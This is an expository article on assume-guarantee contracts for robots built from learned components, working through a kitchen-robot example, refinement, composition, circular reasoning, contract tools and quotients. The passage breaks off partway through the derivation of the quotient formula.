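# Assume-guarantee contracts for robots built from learned components

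## What a contract is and why a robot with learned parts might need one

An assume-guarantee contract is a specification for one component of a larger system. It consists of an assumption, which is what the component requires of everything around it, and a guarantee, which is how the component will behave as long as the assumption holds. Engineers developed the idea for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines such as cars and aircraft in which software controls physical processes and the parts often come from different teams or companies.

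Robots built from learned components are a newer candidate for contracts. In such a robot, a language model picks the steps, and neural networks trained on examples move the arm. An engineer can read the code of a hand-written grasping routine to find out what it needs from the rest of the robot. A trained network has no equivalent code to read. What it needs depends on its training examples, and often nobody has written those requirements down.

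### A kitchen robot and a run without errors

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "warm the soup and bring it to the table". Four kinds of component share the work.

| Component | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Planner (a language model) | The instruction, the object list, reports from the skills | The next skill to run |
| Perception module | Camera images | A list of objects and where each one is |
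| Skills: "place pan", "switch hob", "pour", "carry" (each a learned policy, a network that turns images into motions) | A call from the planner, camera images | Motion targets for the arm, then a report of success or failure |
| Motor controller | Motion targets | Motor commands, and an error if the arm strays from its target |

The layout follows existing systems. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, describes Text2Motion, a planner that connects a language model to a library of learned skills. Text2Motion also infers from the instruction what the finished state should look like, and checks a plan against that state before the robot moves. In another thesis, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), each skill generates its motions and predicts which conditions will hold during them. A standard planner uses these reports to order the skills and to replan. The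 thesis describes the reports as predictions, not independent measurements of success, so a learned skill can report success when it has failed. This problem does not arise in the following run, where every report is correct.

1. The planner outputs six steps: place the pan on the hob, switch the hob on, wait four minutes, pour the soup into a bowl, put the pan back, carry the bowl to the table.
2. "Place pan" sets the pan down on the front ring and reports success. The handle points into the room and sticks out ten centimetres past the edge of the worktop.
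3. The perception module updates its list: pan, on hob; bowl, on worktop. Both entries are right. The list has no entries for handles.
4. "Switch hob" turns the knob, the ring heats up, and the skill reports success.
5. Four minutes later "pour" fills the bowl, "place pan" returns the empty pan to the same spot, and "carry" takes the bowl to the table. All three report success, and the motor controller has logged no error.
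6. The planner compares the goal, warm soup on the table, with the object list. They match, and it stops.

An empty pan now sits on a hot ring with its handle where a passing child can reach it.

Testing the components separately would not have revealed this, since each did its job as its designers had described it. In *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) quote an observation from the engineering literature that fits this case, that a new type of accident arises from interactions among components rather than from the failure of any one of them. They also quote a stronger claim, that almost all system integration failures occur at interfaces, mainly because specifications are incomplete, inconsistent or misunderstood. They give no figures for either claim.

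The two hazards have different causes. The handle was overlooked in the description of a single skill, since "place pan" only had to achieve "pan on hob". The hob was left on because no component was responsible for making sure it was turned off. "Switch hob" turns the ring off only when the planner calls it to do so, and the planner calls only what the goal requires, which was soup on a table. Writing contracts would not by itself have made anyone think of the handle, but it would have confronted whoever assembled the robot with the question of which component was responsible for the hob.

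### From programs to physical systems

The idea began as a way of reasoning about programs. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), which builds on earlier work by Robert Floyd, introduced the notation P {Q} R. It means that if statement P is true before program Q starts, then statement R is true when Q completes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition, which roboticists usually call the effect. For the kitchen:

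> gripper holds pan and ring is clear {place pan} pan is on hob

Hoare also gave a rule for sequences. If the first program turns P into R₁, and the second turns R₁ into R, then running them in order turns P into R. A planner relies on the same rule when it orders its skills so that the effect of each satisfies the precondition of the next, though normally without proof that the individual triples hold.

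Hoare acknowledged that his rules had limits, which matter more for a robot than for a program that divides two numbers. The rules assume that evaluating a condition has no side effects, but a robot that lifts the lid to check whether the soup is warm changes the kitchen. They do not show that the program ever finishes. They also do not cover programs that run in parallel, and in a room with people, a robot normally acts while others are acting too.

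*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) uses the same pair of conditions to divide responsibility. Its example is a courier in Paris. The client provides a parcel of at most five kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. The courier need not deal with parcels that are too heavy or unpaid. In software, the client is the calling program and the courier is the routine it calls. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. If the precondition fails, the routine has no obligation. Meyer argued that each condition should therefore be the responsibility of either the caller or the routine, because redundant checks add code and more code means more places for things to go wrong.

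Most of this carries over to robots, except Meyer's view that a run-time violation is always the sign of a software bug. A robot's precondition can fail without a bug in any program, for example when a child moves the bowl just before "pour" starts.

Preconditions and postconditions suit a routine that finishes and returns a result. In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) point out that such conditions leave continuously changing quantities out of the specification, which is impractical for a machine whose behaviour depends on time. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) therefore placed conditions on whole runs of a system in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, a report for the European research project SPEEDS. A conference paper, *Multiple viewpoint contract-based specification and design* (2008), followed, and *Contracts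 for System Design* (2018) later combined this approach and several rival ones in a single general theory.

The motive for contracts came from industry, where a carmaker integrates subsystems from suppliers who use different methods and rely on unstated conditions. The 2018 monograph proposes making these conditions explicit and assigning each responsibility to a named party. It reproduces a 2008 market survey in which 63 percent of integration, testing and verification tasks in the automotive sector ran late, as did two thirds of those in medical devices. The survey measured delays, not accidents, and did not cover learned components. Still, a robot that combines a language model from one company, a vision network from a second and a grasping policy from a university has much the same supply chain on a smaller scale.

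### The definition

Mallozzi, Nuzzo and colleagues (2023), in *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts*, write specifications for a mobile robot that patrols a building and greets people. They define a contract as a triple (V, A, G):

- V is a set of variables, including the component's inputs and outputs.
- A, the assumption, is a set of behaviours over those variables.
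- G, the guarantee, is another set of behaviours over the same variables.

A behaviour, or trace, records the value of every variable at every step of one run. The assumption A is therefore the set of all entire runs in which the surroundings did what the component needs.

For "place pan", V might include the pan's position and tilt, its handle's position, the gripper's state, what lies on the ring, and whether anything other than the gripper touches the pan. A is the set of runs in which the gripper holds the pan at the start, the ring stays clear, and nobody else touches the pan. G is the set of runs in which the pan never tilts more than ten degrees and comes to rest on the ring with its handle inside the edge of the worktop.

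In this theory a component is a set of behaviours as well: all the runs it can take part in. Connecting two components leaves only the runs that both of them allow, which is the intersection of the two sets. Incer and colleagues can then define the two ways in which a component relates to a contract:

- A component E is an environment for the contract if every behaviour of E lies in A. The 2018 monograph calls this a legal environment.
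- A component M is an implementation of the contract if, for every environment E, all the behaviours of M and E together lie in G.

The second definition can be tested with a single check, against the largest environment it allows, which is A itself. If M meets the guarantee there, it also meets it in every smaller environment. The check is whether M ∩ A ⊆ G, which means that every run of M in which the assumption holds is also a run in which the guarantee holds.

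A legal environment for "place pan" consists of a planner that calls the skill only when the gripper holds the pan, and people in the household who don't interfere. An implementation is any component that puts the pan down as promised in such an environment. It may be a hand-written routine, a small network trained on this one task, or a vision-language-action model, a single large policy that maps camera images and an instruction to motions. The definition refers only to runs, so it applies even to a component whose internals no one can interpret.

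Roboticists also use the word "contract" in a narrower sense. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) presents a "typed planning contract" between a language model and a robot arm. The software accepts a command only if it has the right form, with a known skill and parameters within bounds. A separate check then rejects motions that would cause a collision or that the arm cannot perform. These checks would stop a call to a skill that does not exist, but they would not have stopped the run in the kitchen, because "Switch hob, front ring, on" is a well-formed command and turning the knob causes no collision. An assume-guarantee contract, by contrast, constrains what happens in the world over time.

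### What a component owes once its assumption fails

The test M ∩ A ⊆ G is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of behaviours outside A. So a component meets its contract if each of its runs either satisfies the guarantee or breaks the assumption. This is the logical implication "A implies G", and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a valid implementation this way.

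In a reduced version of "place pan", the only assumption is that the ring stays clear, and the only guarantee is that the handle ends up inside the edge. Four kinds of run are then possible.

| Run | Ring stays clear (in A) | Handle ends inside the edge (in G) | Does the contract permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes |

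Only run 2 breaks the contract. In run 4 the pan lands crooked with its handle out, but the skill still meets its contract because someone slid a chopping board onto the ring while the pan was on its way.

Suppose one designer writes the guarantee as runs 1 and 3, and another, who sees no point in mentioning blocked rings, writes run 1 alone. The two contracts have the same environments and the same implementations, so Incer and colleagues count them as equivalent. To get one standard version of each contract, they replace G with the largest guarantee that leaves its environments and implementations unchanged, which is G ∪ ¬A. Both designers' guarantees then become runs 1, 3 and 4. A contract written this way is in saturated, or canonical, form. Kastenbaum and colleagues proved in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that saturating a contract never changes what satisfies it.

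Saturation therefore permits nothing that the definition didn't already permit, but it makes clear how much that is. Once the assumption fails, the contract requires nothing of the component, which need not stop, report the problem, or even avoid throwing the pan. Anyone who wants acceptable behaviour in that situation has to write a second contract with a weaker assumption.

A behaviour is a whole run, so it lies either inside A or outside it, regardless of the order of events within the run. Suppose "place pan" spills soup in the third second and a child touches the handle in the nineteenth. The touch puts the entire run outside A, so the run satisfies the contract despite the earlier spill. A designer can close this gap by moving the condition "nobody touches the pan" from the assumption into the guarantee, so that the skill must keep the pan level until someone touches it, and must deliver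 the rest of what it promised if nobody does. The new contract accepts more environments and rules out more misbehaviour, so it refines the original.

A component might also break its own assumption. If "place pan" knocks a jar onto the ring, the ring is no longer clear, and under the bare definition the skill no longer has to meet its guarantee. The 2007 report by Benveniste and colleagues prevents this by dividing the variables into those the component controls and those its environment controls. Guarantees can cover only the component's variables, and assumptions only the environment's. The implementation must also handle any history the environment produces on the variables it controls. This division is usually easy for electronic units joined by wires, because each signal has one sender. It is harder in a kitchen, where the gripper, the next skill and the child can all move the pan,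 so none of them has sole control of its position. A workable assumption would have to be about what others put on the ring, and the robot would need some way to tell who put an object there.

### Start, end, and what lies between

Any pair of precondition and effect can be translated into a contract. The assumption A is the set of all runs whose first state satisfies the precondition, and the guarantee G is the set of all runs whose last state satisfies the effect. Not every contract can be translated back into such a pair, because most sets of runs cannot be defined by their first and last states alone.

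Two executions of "place pan" can both begin with the pan in the gripper and end with it on the hob, so the same precondition and effect fit both. In one, the arm carries the pan level and low. In the other, it swings the pan across the room, spills hot soup, brushes the knob of the neighbouring ring and then resets it. The contract's ten-degree limit rules out the second execution. The contract could also include a frame condition, which states what the skill must leave unchanged, such as the knobs.

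An assumption can likewise cover the whole time a skill runs. A precondition can require that the ring be clear when the skill starts, but not that it stay clear for the eight seconds the arm needs to get there. A skill trained in an empty laboratory kitchen may well depend on the ring staying clear.

None of this was necessary to catch the problem with the handle, because "handle inside the edge" is an ordinary effect that a longer list of effects would have included. The hob, however, was correctly on in step 4 and became a hazard later, after "switch hob" had finished and reported, so no condition on the start or end of that skill can express the difference.

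To write such conditions down, engineers use temporal logic, a notation for statements about behaviours over time. It starts from predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a single moment such as "pan on hob", and adds operators that range over the moments of a run. The operator "always" (textbooks write it G, for "globally") requires a statement to hold at every step:

> always (pan on hob and gripper empty → handle inside edge)

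The arrow means "implies". The kitchen run breaks this formula in step 2, when the gripper lets go. "Eventually" (F, for "finally" or "future") requires a statement to hold at some step, now or later:

> eventually (soup on table)

The run satisfies this one, which is more or less the only thing the planner took into account. Each of the two operators can be defined from the other, since a statement always holds exactly when its negation does not eventually hold.

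Plain "eventually" sets no time limit. A hob that someone turns off the next morning is a hob that was eventually off. Signal temporal logic, an extension that Kastenbaum and colleagues mention as a basis for contracts on the safety of autonomous vehicles, attaches time intervals to the operators and allows comparisons with measured quantities, such as a tilt below ten degrees. With a deadline, the missing duty becomes:

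> always (soup in bowl → within 60 seconds, hob off)

The run breaks this formula a minute after the pouring, while every component is still reporting success. A monitor, which is a program that checks the run against the contract, could check for this specific violation. The formula also shows why no component was responsible for the duty. Neither "Switch hob" nor the planner can guarantee it alone, because "Switch hob" acts only when called and the planner cannot turn the knob itself.

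### Mixing proof and testing

Engineers can write contracts for a robot before anyone can prove theorems about its neural networks. In *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020) worked through the example of a rover that inspects targets on a grid map. In its chain of three components, a detector finds obstacles in camera images, a planner computes obstacle-free routes, and an agent picks the shortest route. Each component has a contract of the form "if the assumption holds on the input, then eventually the guarantee holds on the output". Each component's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption, so the three contracts together imply that the rover, given valid input, eventually selects the shortest route to its goal.

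The three links rest on different kinds of evidence. Cardoso and colleagues verified the planner and the agent with formal methods, but they assigned the detector to testing because it may contain a learned part that formal verification cannot handle. The conclusion about the rover is therefore only as reliable as those tests, and the proofs for later links cannot make up for an obstacle that the detector missed. Proofs also have a weakness, as they note, because they usually apply to a simplified model of a component, whereas tests run on the actual code. The contract gives the detector's tests a precise target. The detector must report an obstacle at a grid point whenever there is one there, because the planner's proof assumes that it does.

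## How contracts refine one another and combine

The rover's contracts fitted together because someone had checked each component's guarantee against the next component's assumption. Contract theory generalizes that check into rules for comparing and combining contracts, which an engineer can apply without examining the components' internals. These rules are not enough when two components rely on each other, as is common in robots. That case needs an extra rule about time.

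### When one contract can replace another

Suppose the maker of "place pan" releases an update. The old contract assumed that nobody would nudge the pan, and it guaranteed a tilt of at most ten degrees. The new version works even if a person nudges the pan, and it keeps the tilt to five degrees or less. Because the new contract assumes less and guarantees more, the household can install the update without rechecking the planner or the other skills.

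The new contract refines the old one. For two saturated contracts C = (A, G) and C′ = (A′, G′), the definition is:

> C refines C′ if A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′

The inclusions point in opposite directions because a weaker assumption allows more runs and is therefore a larger set, while a stronger guarantee allows fewer and is a smaller set. An engineer replacing C′ with C wants every environment that suited C′ to suit C as well, and every implementation of C to implement C′ too. Incer and colleagues derive the formula from these two requirements.

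The two designers who described the blocked ring wrote equivalent contracts, but if they compared their guarantees as written, the shorter one would look stricter. Saturating both contracts before comparing them removes this false difference.

Many pairs of contracts are not comparable, meaning that neither refines the other. For example, an update that halves the tilt but needs thirty centimetres of free worktop around the ring has a better guarantee but a more demanding assumption, so someone has to check whether this kitchen has the space.

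One component can also have several contracts. "Place pan" might have its usual contract and a second one that assumes nothing and guarantees that the skill never releases the pan more than two centimetres above a surface. The conjunction of the two has the assumption A₁ ∪ A₂ and the guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂. The skill must then set the pan down gently in every run, and must also tuck the handle in if the ring stays clear. Conjunction is the formal way to add the fallback contract that a designer needs in case the main assumption fails.

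### Joining the contracts of two components

Composition answers a different question. Given two components with contracts C₁ and C₂, what can the pair promise, and what does it need from everything outside the pair? Incer and colleagues, who credit the principle to Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, define the composite as the most refined contract that meets three conditions. For any implementations M₁ and M₂ and any environment E of the composite:

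- M₁ and M₂ together implement the composite.
- M₁ and E together are an environment for C₂.
- M₂ and E together are an environment for C₁.

For saturated contracts, these conditions have a single solution:

> G = G₁ ∩ G₂
>
> A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The guarantee is an intersection because a run of the pair is a run of both components, so it must satisfy both guarantees. The assumption comes from two conditions on E. The largest component that implements C₁ is the set G₁ itself, and any run it shares with E must lie in A₂, so every run of E must lie either in A₂ or outside G₁. By the same reasoning, every run of E must lie either in A₁ or outside G₂. In a saturated contract, every run outside the guarantee lies inside the assumption, because the guarantee already includes every run outside the assumption. Expanding the intersection of the two conditions and dropping the redundant terms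 gives the formula above.

In words, the outside world must satisfy both assumptions, except in runs that two correct components would never produce. The exception allows one component to satisfy the other's assumption. Suppose "carry" guarantees that successive motion targets are at most one centimetre apart, as long as nobody pulls the bowl out of the gripper. The motor controller assumes targets at most two centimetres apart and a steady power supply. Together, they need to assume only that nobody pulls the bowl away and the power stays steady. They need no assumption about targets, because a run with targets three centimetres apart and an undisturbed bowl would violate the guarantee of "carry". Mallozzi and colleagues also explain the extra term by noting that each contract may already guarantee part of what the other assumes.

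*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the formula for any number of components, and describes the result as the strongest contract that a system satisfies when each component meets its own. Kastenbaum and colleagues used a proof assistant to confirm that the set formulas agree with the more intuitive definitions based on environments and implementations.

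Composition also preserves refinement. If a new contract for "carry" refines the old one, then composing it with the motor controller's contract gives a composite that refines the old composite. This lets a company give each supplier a separate contract. The company first checks on paper that the composite of the suppliers' contracts refines the contract for the whole robot. Each supplier then tests its component against its own contract, and the company doesn't have to repeat its check when a supplier ships a better component.

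### Skills in sequence and contracts at two levels

The composition formula applies directly to components that run at the same time and exchange signals, such as the perception module and a skill that is moving the arm. Skills that run one after another need a check that the earlier skill's effect implies the later skill's precondition, as in Hoare's rule for sequences.

Suppose "pour" guarantees that the soup ends at least two centimetres below the rim of the bowl, and "carry" requires at least one centimetre and an empty gripper. "Pour" meets the soup requirement but doesn't guarantee an empty gripper, and the gripper still holds the pan, so the planner can't put "carry" directly after "pour". Adding "place pan" between them empties the gripper, but the contract for "place pan" has no clause about soup in bowls. The guarantees of "pour" and "place pan" together imply the requirements of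 "carry" only if "place pan" also has a frame condition that it leaves the bowl undisturbed.

Cardoso and colleagues give a second rule besides the one that linked the rover's components in a chain. It covers branching, where the next component reads only part of the output, as when the planner and the skills each use part of the object list. Both rules guarantee only that something happens "eventually", so if six chained skills each eventually finish, the soup will eventually be delivered, but there is no guarantee of when. To guarantee a delivery time, a designer has to put deadlines into the individual contracts and add them up, including the planner's pauses.

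Refinement connects contracts written at different levels of detail. The planner uses an abstract contract for "place pan", under which the pan ends up on the hob if the gripper holds it and the ring is clear when the skill starts. The engineers who trained the skill have a detailed contract covering angles, distances and eight seconds of motion. The planner can rely on the abstract contract only if the detailed one refines it.

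The guarantees usually pass the check, since a level pan with its handle inside the edge is still a pan on the hob. The check is likely to fail on the assumptions. The detailed contract assumes that the ring *stays* clear and that nobody touches the pan, and the abstract contract mentions neither. A run in which a child slides a chopping board onto the ring in the fourth second satisfies the abstract assumption and breaks the detailed one, so A′ is not a subset of A. The refinement fails because a more detailed contract may add guarantees but not assumptions. The engineers can make the skill robust to chopping boards or add the missing assumption to the abstract contract, where the planner has to deal with it.

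The two contracts also use different variables, so their sets can't be compared by inclusion until both use the same ones. Benveniste and colleagues, in their 2007 report, extend the contracts to a common set of variables before combining them. For the kitchen, someone must also define "pan on hob" in measured terms, perhaps as the pan's centre being within three centimetres of the ring's centre. An error in that definition would invalidate the refinement even if the proof itself were sound.

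The same check applies when several parts must together meet one contract. *Contract-Based Reasoning* (Quinton, Graf and Passerone, 2010) describes how engineers split a system into subcomponents and choose a contract for each, so that any implementations of those contracts jointly satisfy the contract of the whole system.

### Two components that rely on each other

To pour the soup the robot first has to grasp the pan, and while the arm moves, the perception module keeps track of the handle. Each component depends on the other:

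- Perception guarantees a position error of at most 1 cm if the arm moves at no more than 0.2 m/s, because faster motion blurs the images.
- The grasp skill guarantees a speed of at most 0.2 m/s and a tilt of at most 10 degrees if the position error is at most 1 cm. With a larger error the handle seems to jump about, and the skill makes fast corrections to follow it.

The two contracts together do not ensure that the arm moves slowly and the error stays small, even though each contract's promise satisfies the other's assumption. Let E be the set of runs in which the error stays within 1 cm, S the set in which the speed stays within 0.2 m/s, and T the set in which the tilt stays within 10 degrees. The perception contract has the assumption S and the saturated guarantee E ∪ ¬S. The grasp contract has the assumption E and the saturated guarantee (S ∩ T) ∪ ¬E.

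| Error within 1 cm (E) | Speed within 0.2 m/s (S) | Tilt within 10° (T) | Perception contract | Grasp contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | kept | kept |
| yes | yes | no | kept | broken |
| yes | no | either | kept | broken |
| no | yes | either | broken | kept |
| no | no | either | kept | kept |

In the last row, the arm swings towards a pan of hot soup at half a metre per second. The images blur, the position error reaches four centimetres, and the grasp skill keeps correcting at full speed. Both components still meet their contracts for the whole run, because the perception contract guarantees nothing during fast motion and the grasp contract guarantees nothing when the positions it receives are bad.

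The composition formula gives the same result. Intersecting the two guarantees leaves the first and last rows of the table:

> G = (E ∩ S ∩ T) ∪ (¬E ∩ ¬S)

For the assumption, the formula takes the runs in E ∩ S and adds every run outside G. That covers everything except the last row:

> A = E ∪ S

So the pair guarantees slow, accurate and level motion, on the assumption that at least one of error and speed stays within its limit. But both quantities are internal to the pair, so no person in the kitchen or other component can keep either one within its limit. The assumption therefore requires something of the environment that only the pair can provide. The composite does not refine the contract the designer wanted, which has no assumption and the guarantee E ∩ S ∩ T. Together, "S implies E" and "E implies S" establish only that S and E are either both true or both false.

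### Reasoning one step at a time

The gap comes from treating a run as a single object, as happened with the soup that "place pan" spilled before a child touched the handle. In an actual run, something has to go wrong first. Contracts that refer to the order of events can use this. Suppose that time passes in steps numbered from 0, and rewrite the two contracts so that each promise at a step depends only on earlier steps:

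Under the perception contract, if the speed was within its limit at every step before t, the error is within its limit at step t. Under the grasp contract, if the error was within its limit at every step before t, the speed and the tilt are within their limits at step t.

At step 0 there are no earlier steps, so both conditions hold trivially and both components must meet their guarantees. Because they do, both conditions also hold at step 1, and both components must meet their guarantees again. In general, if everything was within limits up to step t − 1, both contracts require it to be within limits at step t. By induction, the error, speed and tilt stay within their limits for the whole run. The bad row of the table is now impossible, because any run in which the limits fail has an earliest step at which one of them failed, and the component responsible for that limit would have broken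 its contract at that step.

The argument holds only if the arm is slow and the position accurate at the start, before either component relies on the other. It therefore does not cover a robot switched on in mid-swing. Any assumptions the contracts make about the outside world, such as adequate light, must also have been true up to the step in question.

The loop also needs a delay. Suppose perception's guarantee at step t depended on the speed up to and including step t, and the grasp skill's guarantee depended on the error at step t. Then both guarantees could again fail at the same step without violating either contract, because each failure would break the other's assumption. Making one guarantee depend only on earlier steps is enough to prevent this. If the grasp skill's guarantee on speed at step t depends only on earlier errors, it can be established first, and perception's guarantee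 at step t can then rely on it.

Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, distinguish weak from strong contract satisfaction for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, as when a gripper makes contact. A component satisfies a contract *weakly* if its guarantee holds at any given moment provided the assumption has held up to and including that moment. Weak satisfaction is sufficient when each component feeds the next in a cascade, but strong satisfaction is required when outputs feed back into inputs. The paper also gives conditions under which weak satisfaction leads to strong satisfaction.

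In continuous time there is no next step, so a guarantee has to outlast its assumption by some margin. The margin can't shrink without limit, because if it were half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth, the induction would never get past the first second. A fixed minimum avoids this, and a real robot often has one, since the arm can only react to an image after the camera has taken it and the network has processed it. The proof then relies on a delay that control engineers normally try to shorten.

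The rule also applies only to promises that fail at a definite moment, such as "the error is always within 1 cm". Suppose "carry" promises to report eventually if the planner eventually confirms, and the planner promises to confirm eventually if the report eventually arrives. They can wait for each other forever without either breaking its promise, and there is no first step at which either went wrong.

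Even where the rule applies, it is brittle. After a single frame with an error of 1.2 cm, perhaps from a reflection on the pan, the grasp skill no longer has to meet its guarantee for the rest of the run. Designers who want the pair to recover need contracts whose guarantees apply again once the assumptions hold again.

Researchers have used the same kind of induction to prove safety properties of software protocols. An inductive invariant is a statement that is true at the start, that every possible step preserves, and that implies the safety property. In the kitchen it would be "error, speed and tilt are all within their limits". Such statements are hard to find for a large system, so Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, split the system into components, give each a contract, and look for a local invariant that only the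 component's own steps have to preserve. Together, the local invariants form an invariant of the whole system. They applied the method to Two Phase Commit, a standard protocol by which databases agree whether to commit a transaction, and to an industrial protocol used at MongoDB. By their account, the MongoDB protocol was beyond all existing automatic methods, and they found its invariant semi-automatically. Both protocols have exact rules for every step, but a learned grasping policy has no such rules to check, so engineers would have to gather evidence by testing whether slow motion reliably follows a history of small errors.

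An engineer may prefer to remove the loop. If the motor controller caps the arm at 0.2 m/s regardless of the targets it receives, the speed no longer depends on perception. The cap then lets perception guarantee its accuracy, which in turn lets the grasp skill guarantee its tilt. However, the arm is slow, and the cap has to be reliable even when everything above it is wrong.

### What the tools compute

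Contracts defined as sets are easy to reason about by hand, but software needs them written as formulas, and the kind of formula determines what a tool can do.

| Tool | Kind of formula | What it does with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Pacti | Linear inequalities, propositional logic | Computes composites and missing contracts, checks refinement |
| AGREE | Temporal logic about the past | Checks that component contracts refine the system's contract |
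| OCRA | Temporal logic | Checks refinement by generating formulas to prove |
| CROME | Linear temporal logic | Joins formulas with logical connectives and passes them to a model checker |
| Pacti with GR(1) | A fragment of temporal logic | Computes composites and missing contracts, sometimes approximately |

AGREE and OCRA take a decomposition that a designer has already written and verify it level by level. In AGREE's logic, statements such as "the error has been within 1 cm until now" describe the run so far, which is the form that step-by-step reasoning requires. CROME is the framework that Mallozzi and colleagues built for their patrol robot.

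*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) describes a tool that computes new contracts from existing ones. The composition formula contains the internal signals between components, and its results grow longer with every use. Pacti therefore restricts assumptions to a component's inputs and guarantees to its inputs and outputs, and it eliminates every internal signal from the result.

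Two buffers in series show the procedure. The first accepts an input i of at most 2 and guarantees an output o no larger than i. The second accepts an o of at most 1 and guarantees a final output o′ no larger than o. Since the first buffer guarantees only that o doesn't exceed i, o is certain to stay at or below 1 only if i does. Pacti therefore eliminates o and returns the assumption i ≤ 1 and the guarantee o′ ≤ i. The result may be looser than the exact composite, which is safe because a system that meets the exact contract also meets any looser one. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) applies Pacti to aerospace designs. Pacti can also derive what a missing component would have to do, using a related operation called the quotient.

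Pacti would reject the grasping example. Its algorithm stops with the error "Contracts are not composable" if two components drive each other's inputs and the assumptions of both depend on those inputs. An engineer would have to break the loop, for example with the speed cap, or prove the step-by-step argument outside Pacti.

Linear inequalities also lack a notion of time, so Pacti in its original form could not express "the hob is off within 60 seconds". *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) extends Pacti to GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic whose formulas combine clauses about what holds at the start, what holds at every step, and what recurs infinitely often. In the kitchen these could be "the hob is off at the start", "whenever the gripper is empty, the handle is inside the edge" and "the hob is off again and again". A clause can refer to a fixed number of future steps.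 With one-second steps, a clause can express the hob deadline, but it must cover 60 steps.

Eliminating internal signals is again the hard part, because the exact result may no longer be a GR(1) formula. Suppose a camera keeps taking pictures at times that can't be predicted from outside, and the system needs infinitely many of them to show a lit room. The only sufficient condition is that the light eventually stays on forever, but "eventually always" is not one of the three kinds of clause GR(1) allows. The extension therefore uses sound approximations. On 16,000 random test cases, its procedures never produced an unsound result. On the nontrivial problems, they were exact in 35.3 percent of cases when deriving assumptions and 78.6 percent when deriving guarantees.

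The paper's main example is emergency braking in a car, with a supervisor that issues speed commands, a vehicle that follows them, and a component that predicts the remaining distance to an obstacle. Each contract was reasonable by itself, but composing them revealed a condition that none of them contained: the obstacle must be at least 20 metres away whenever no warning is active. Between 15 and 20 metres, the supervisor does not warn and may command a speed in m/s of a tenth of the distance in metres, such as 1.6 m/s at 16 metres. But the vehicle's contract assumes a commanded speed of at least 2 m/s whenever the vehicle is supposed to be moving.

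Computing the composite and a quotient for the same example took a median of 0.93 seconds in total, but the time rises steeply with the number of signals to eliminate. On one family of yes-or-no problems, it rose from 0.06 seconds for two signals to 27 seconds for six, and eight took more than ten minutes. A kitchen robot described by dozens of predicates would need interfaces with few signals. The three braking components also form a chain, so the example doesn't test a loop like the one between perception and grasping.

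### Promises that need foresight

A contract can pass all of these checks and still be impossible to implement. In the set definition, a component with no runs implements every contract, because it never produces a run that breaks one. The 2007 report requires an implementation to handle any history of its environment. This rule excludes components with no runs but still allows one whose present actions depend on future events.

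Suppose there is one portion of soup, and the contract for "pour" reads:

- Assumption: at some point, nobody touches the bowl for five seconds.
- Guarantee: the robot pours exactly once, and nobody touches the bowl during the five seconds after it starts.

Every run that satisfies the assumption contains a suitable moment to start, so each sequence of touches has a correct response. But the robot has to choose when to start before it knows what the child will do. Whenever it starts, the child may reach for the bowl one second later and then leave it alone for the rest of the evening, in which case the guarantee fails even though the assumption holds. The guarantee also fails if the robot never starts.

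A contract is realizable if some component can keep it by reacting only to what has happened so far. In *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023), this means that the system has a strategy that secures the guarantee G in every play where the environment satisfies the assumption A. A contract in linear temporal logic is realizable exactly when the formula "A implies G" is realizable. Mallozzi and colleagues check this with software that constructs a controller, a finite machine whose output at each step depends on its state and the current input.

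Refinement does not rule out unrealizable contracts, because strengthening a guarantee always counts as refinement, even when no component could meet it. The contract for "pour" becomes realizable if it assumes that nobody touches the bowl for five seconds after the robot begins to pour. The robot then no longer has to predict what the child will do, but the people in the kitchen must leave the bowl alone during that time, and someone needs to tell them this.

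## Working out what a missing component owes its neighbours

Composition derives a contract for the whole from contracts for the parts, but engineers often have to derive the contract for a missing part from the contracts for the whole and the other parts. For example, a robot maker may have a perception module and a motor controller, and have promised customers how the robot will behave, but still need someone to build or train the "carry" skill. The contract for that skill must require enough to ensure that the robot behaves as promised when every part meets its contract, without ruling out skills that would work.

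The quotient is the contract that avoids both mistakes. Given the system's contract C and the contract C₁ of the components already in place, the quotient C/C₁ is the least demanding contract for the missing component that still secures C. Its defining property is:

> C′ composed with C₁ refines C if and only if C′ refines C/C₁

So the maker can safely hand over any contract that refines the quotient, and no other. The 2018 monograph still reported that nobody knew of a quotient for assume-guarantee contracts. In the same year Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, in *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, gave one. For saturated contracts C = (A, G) and C₁ = (A₁, G₁) it is:

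> assumption: A ∩ G₁
>
> guarantee: (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁)

The formula follows from the same three conditions that define composition, with a different unknown. Let (A′, G′) be the contract of the missing component.

- The two components together must deliver what the system promises, so G′ ∩ G₁ ⊆ G.
- The outside world and the missing component must form a suitable environment for the existing one, so A ∩ G′ ⊆ A₁.
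- The outside world and the existing component must form a suitable environment for the missing one, so A ∩ G₁ ⊆ A′.

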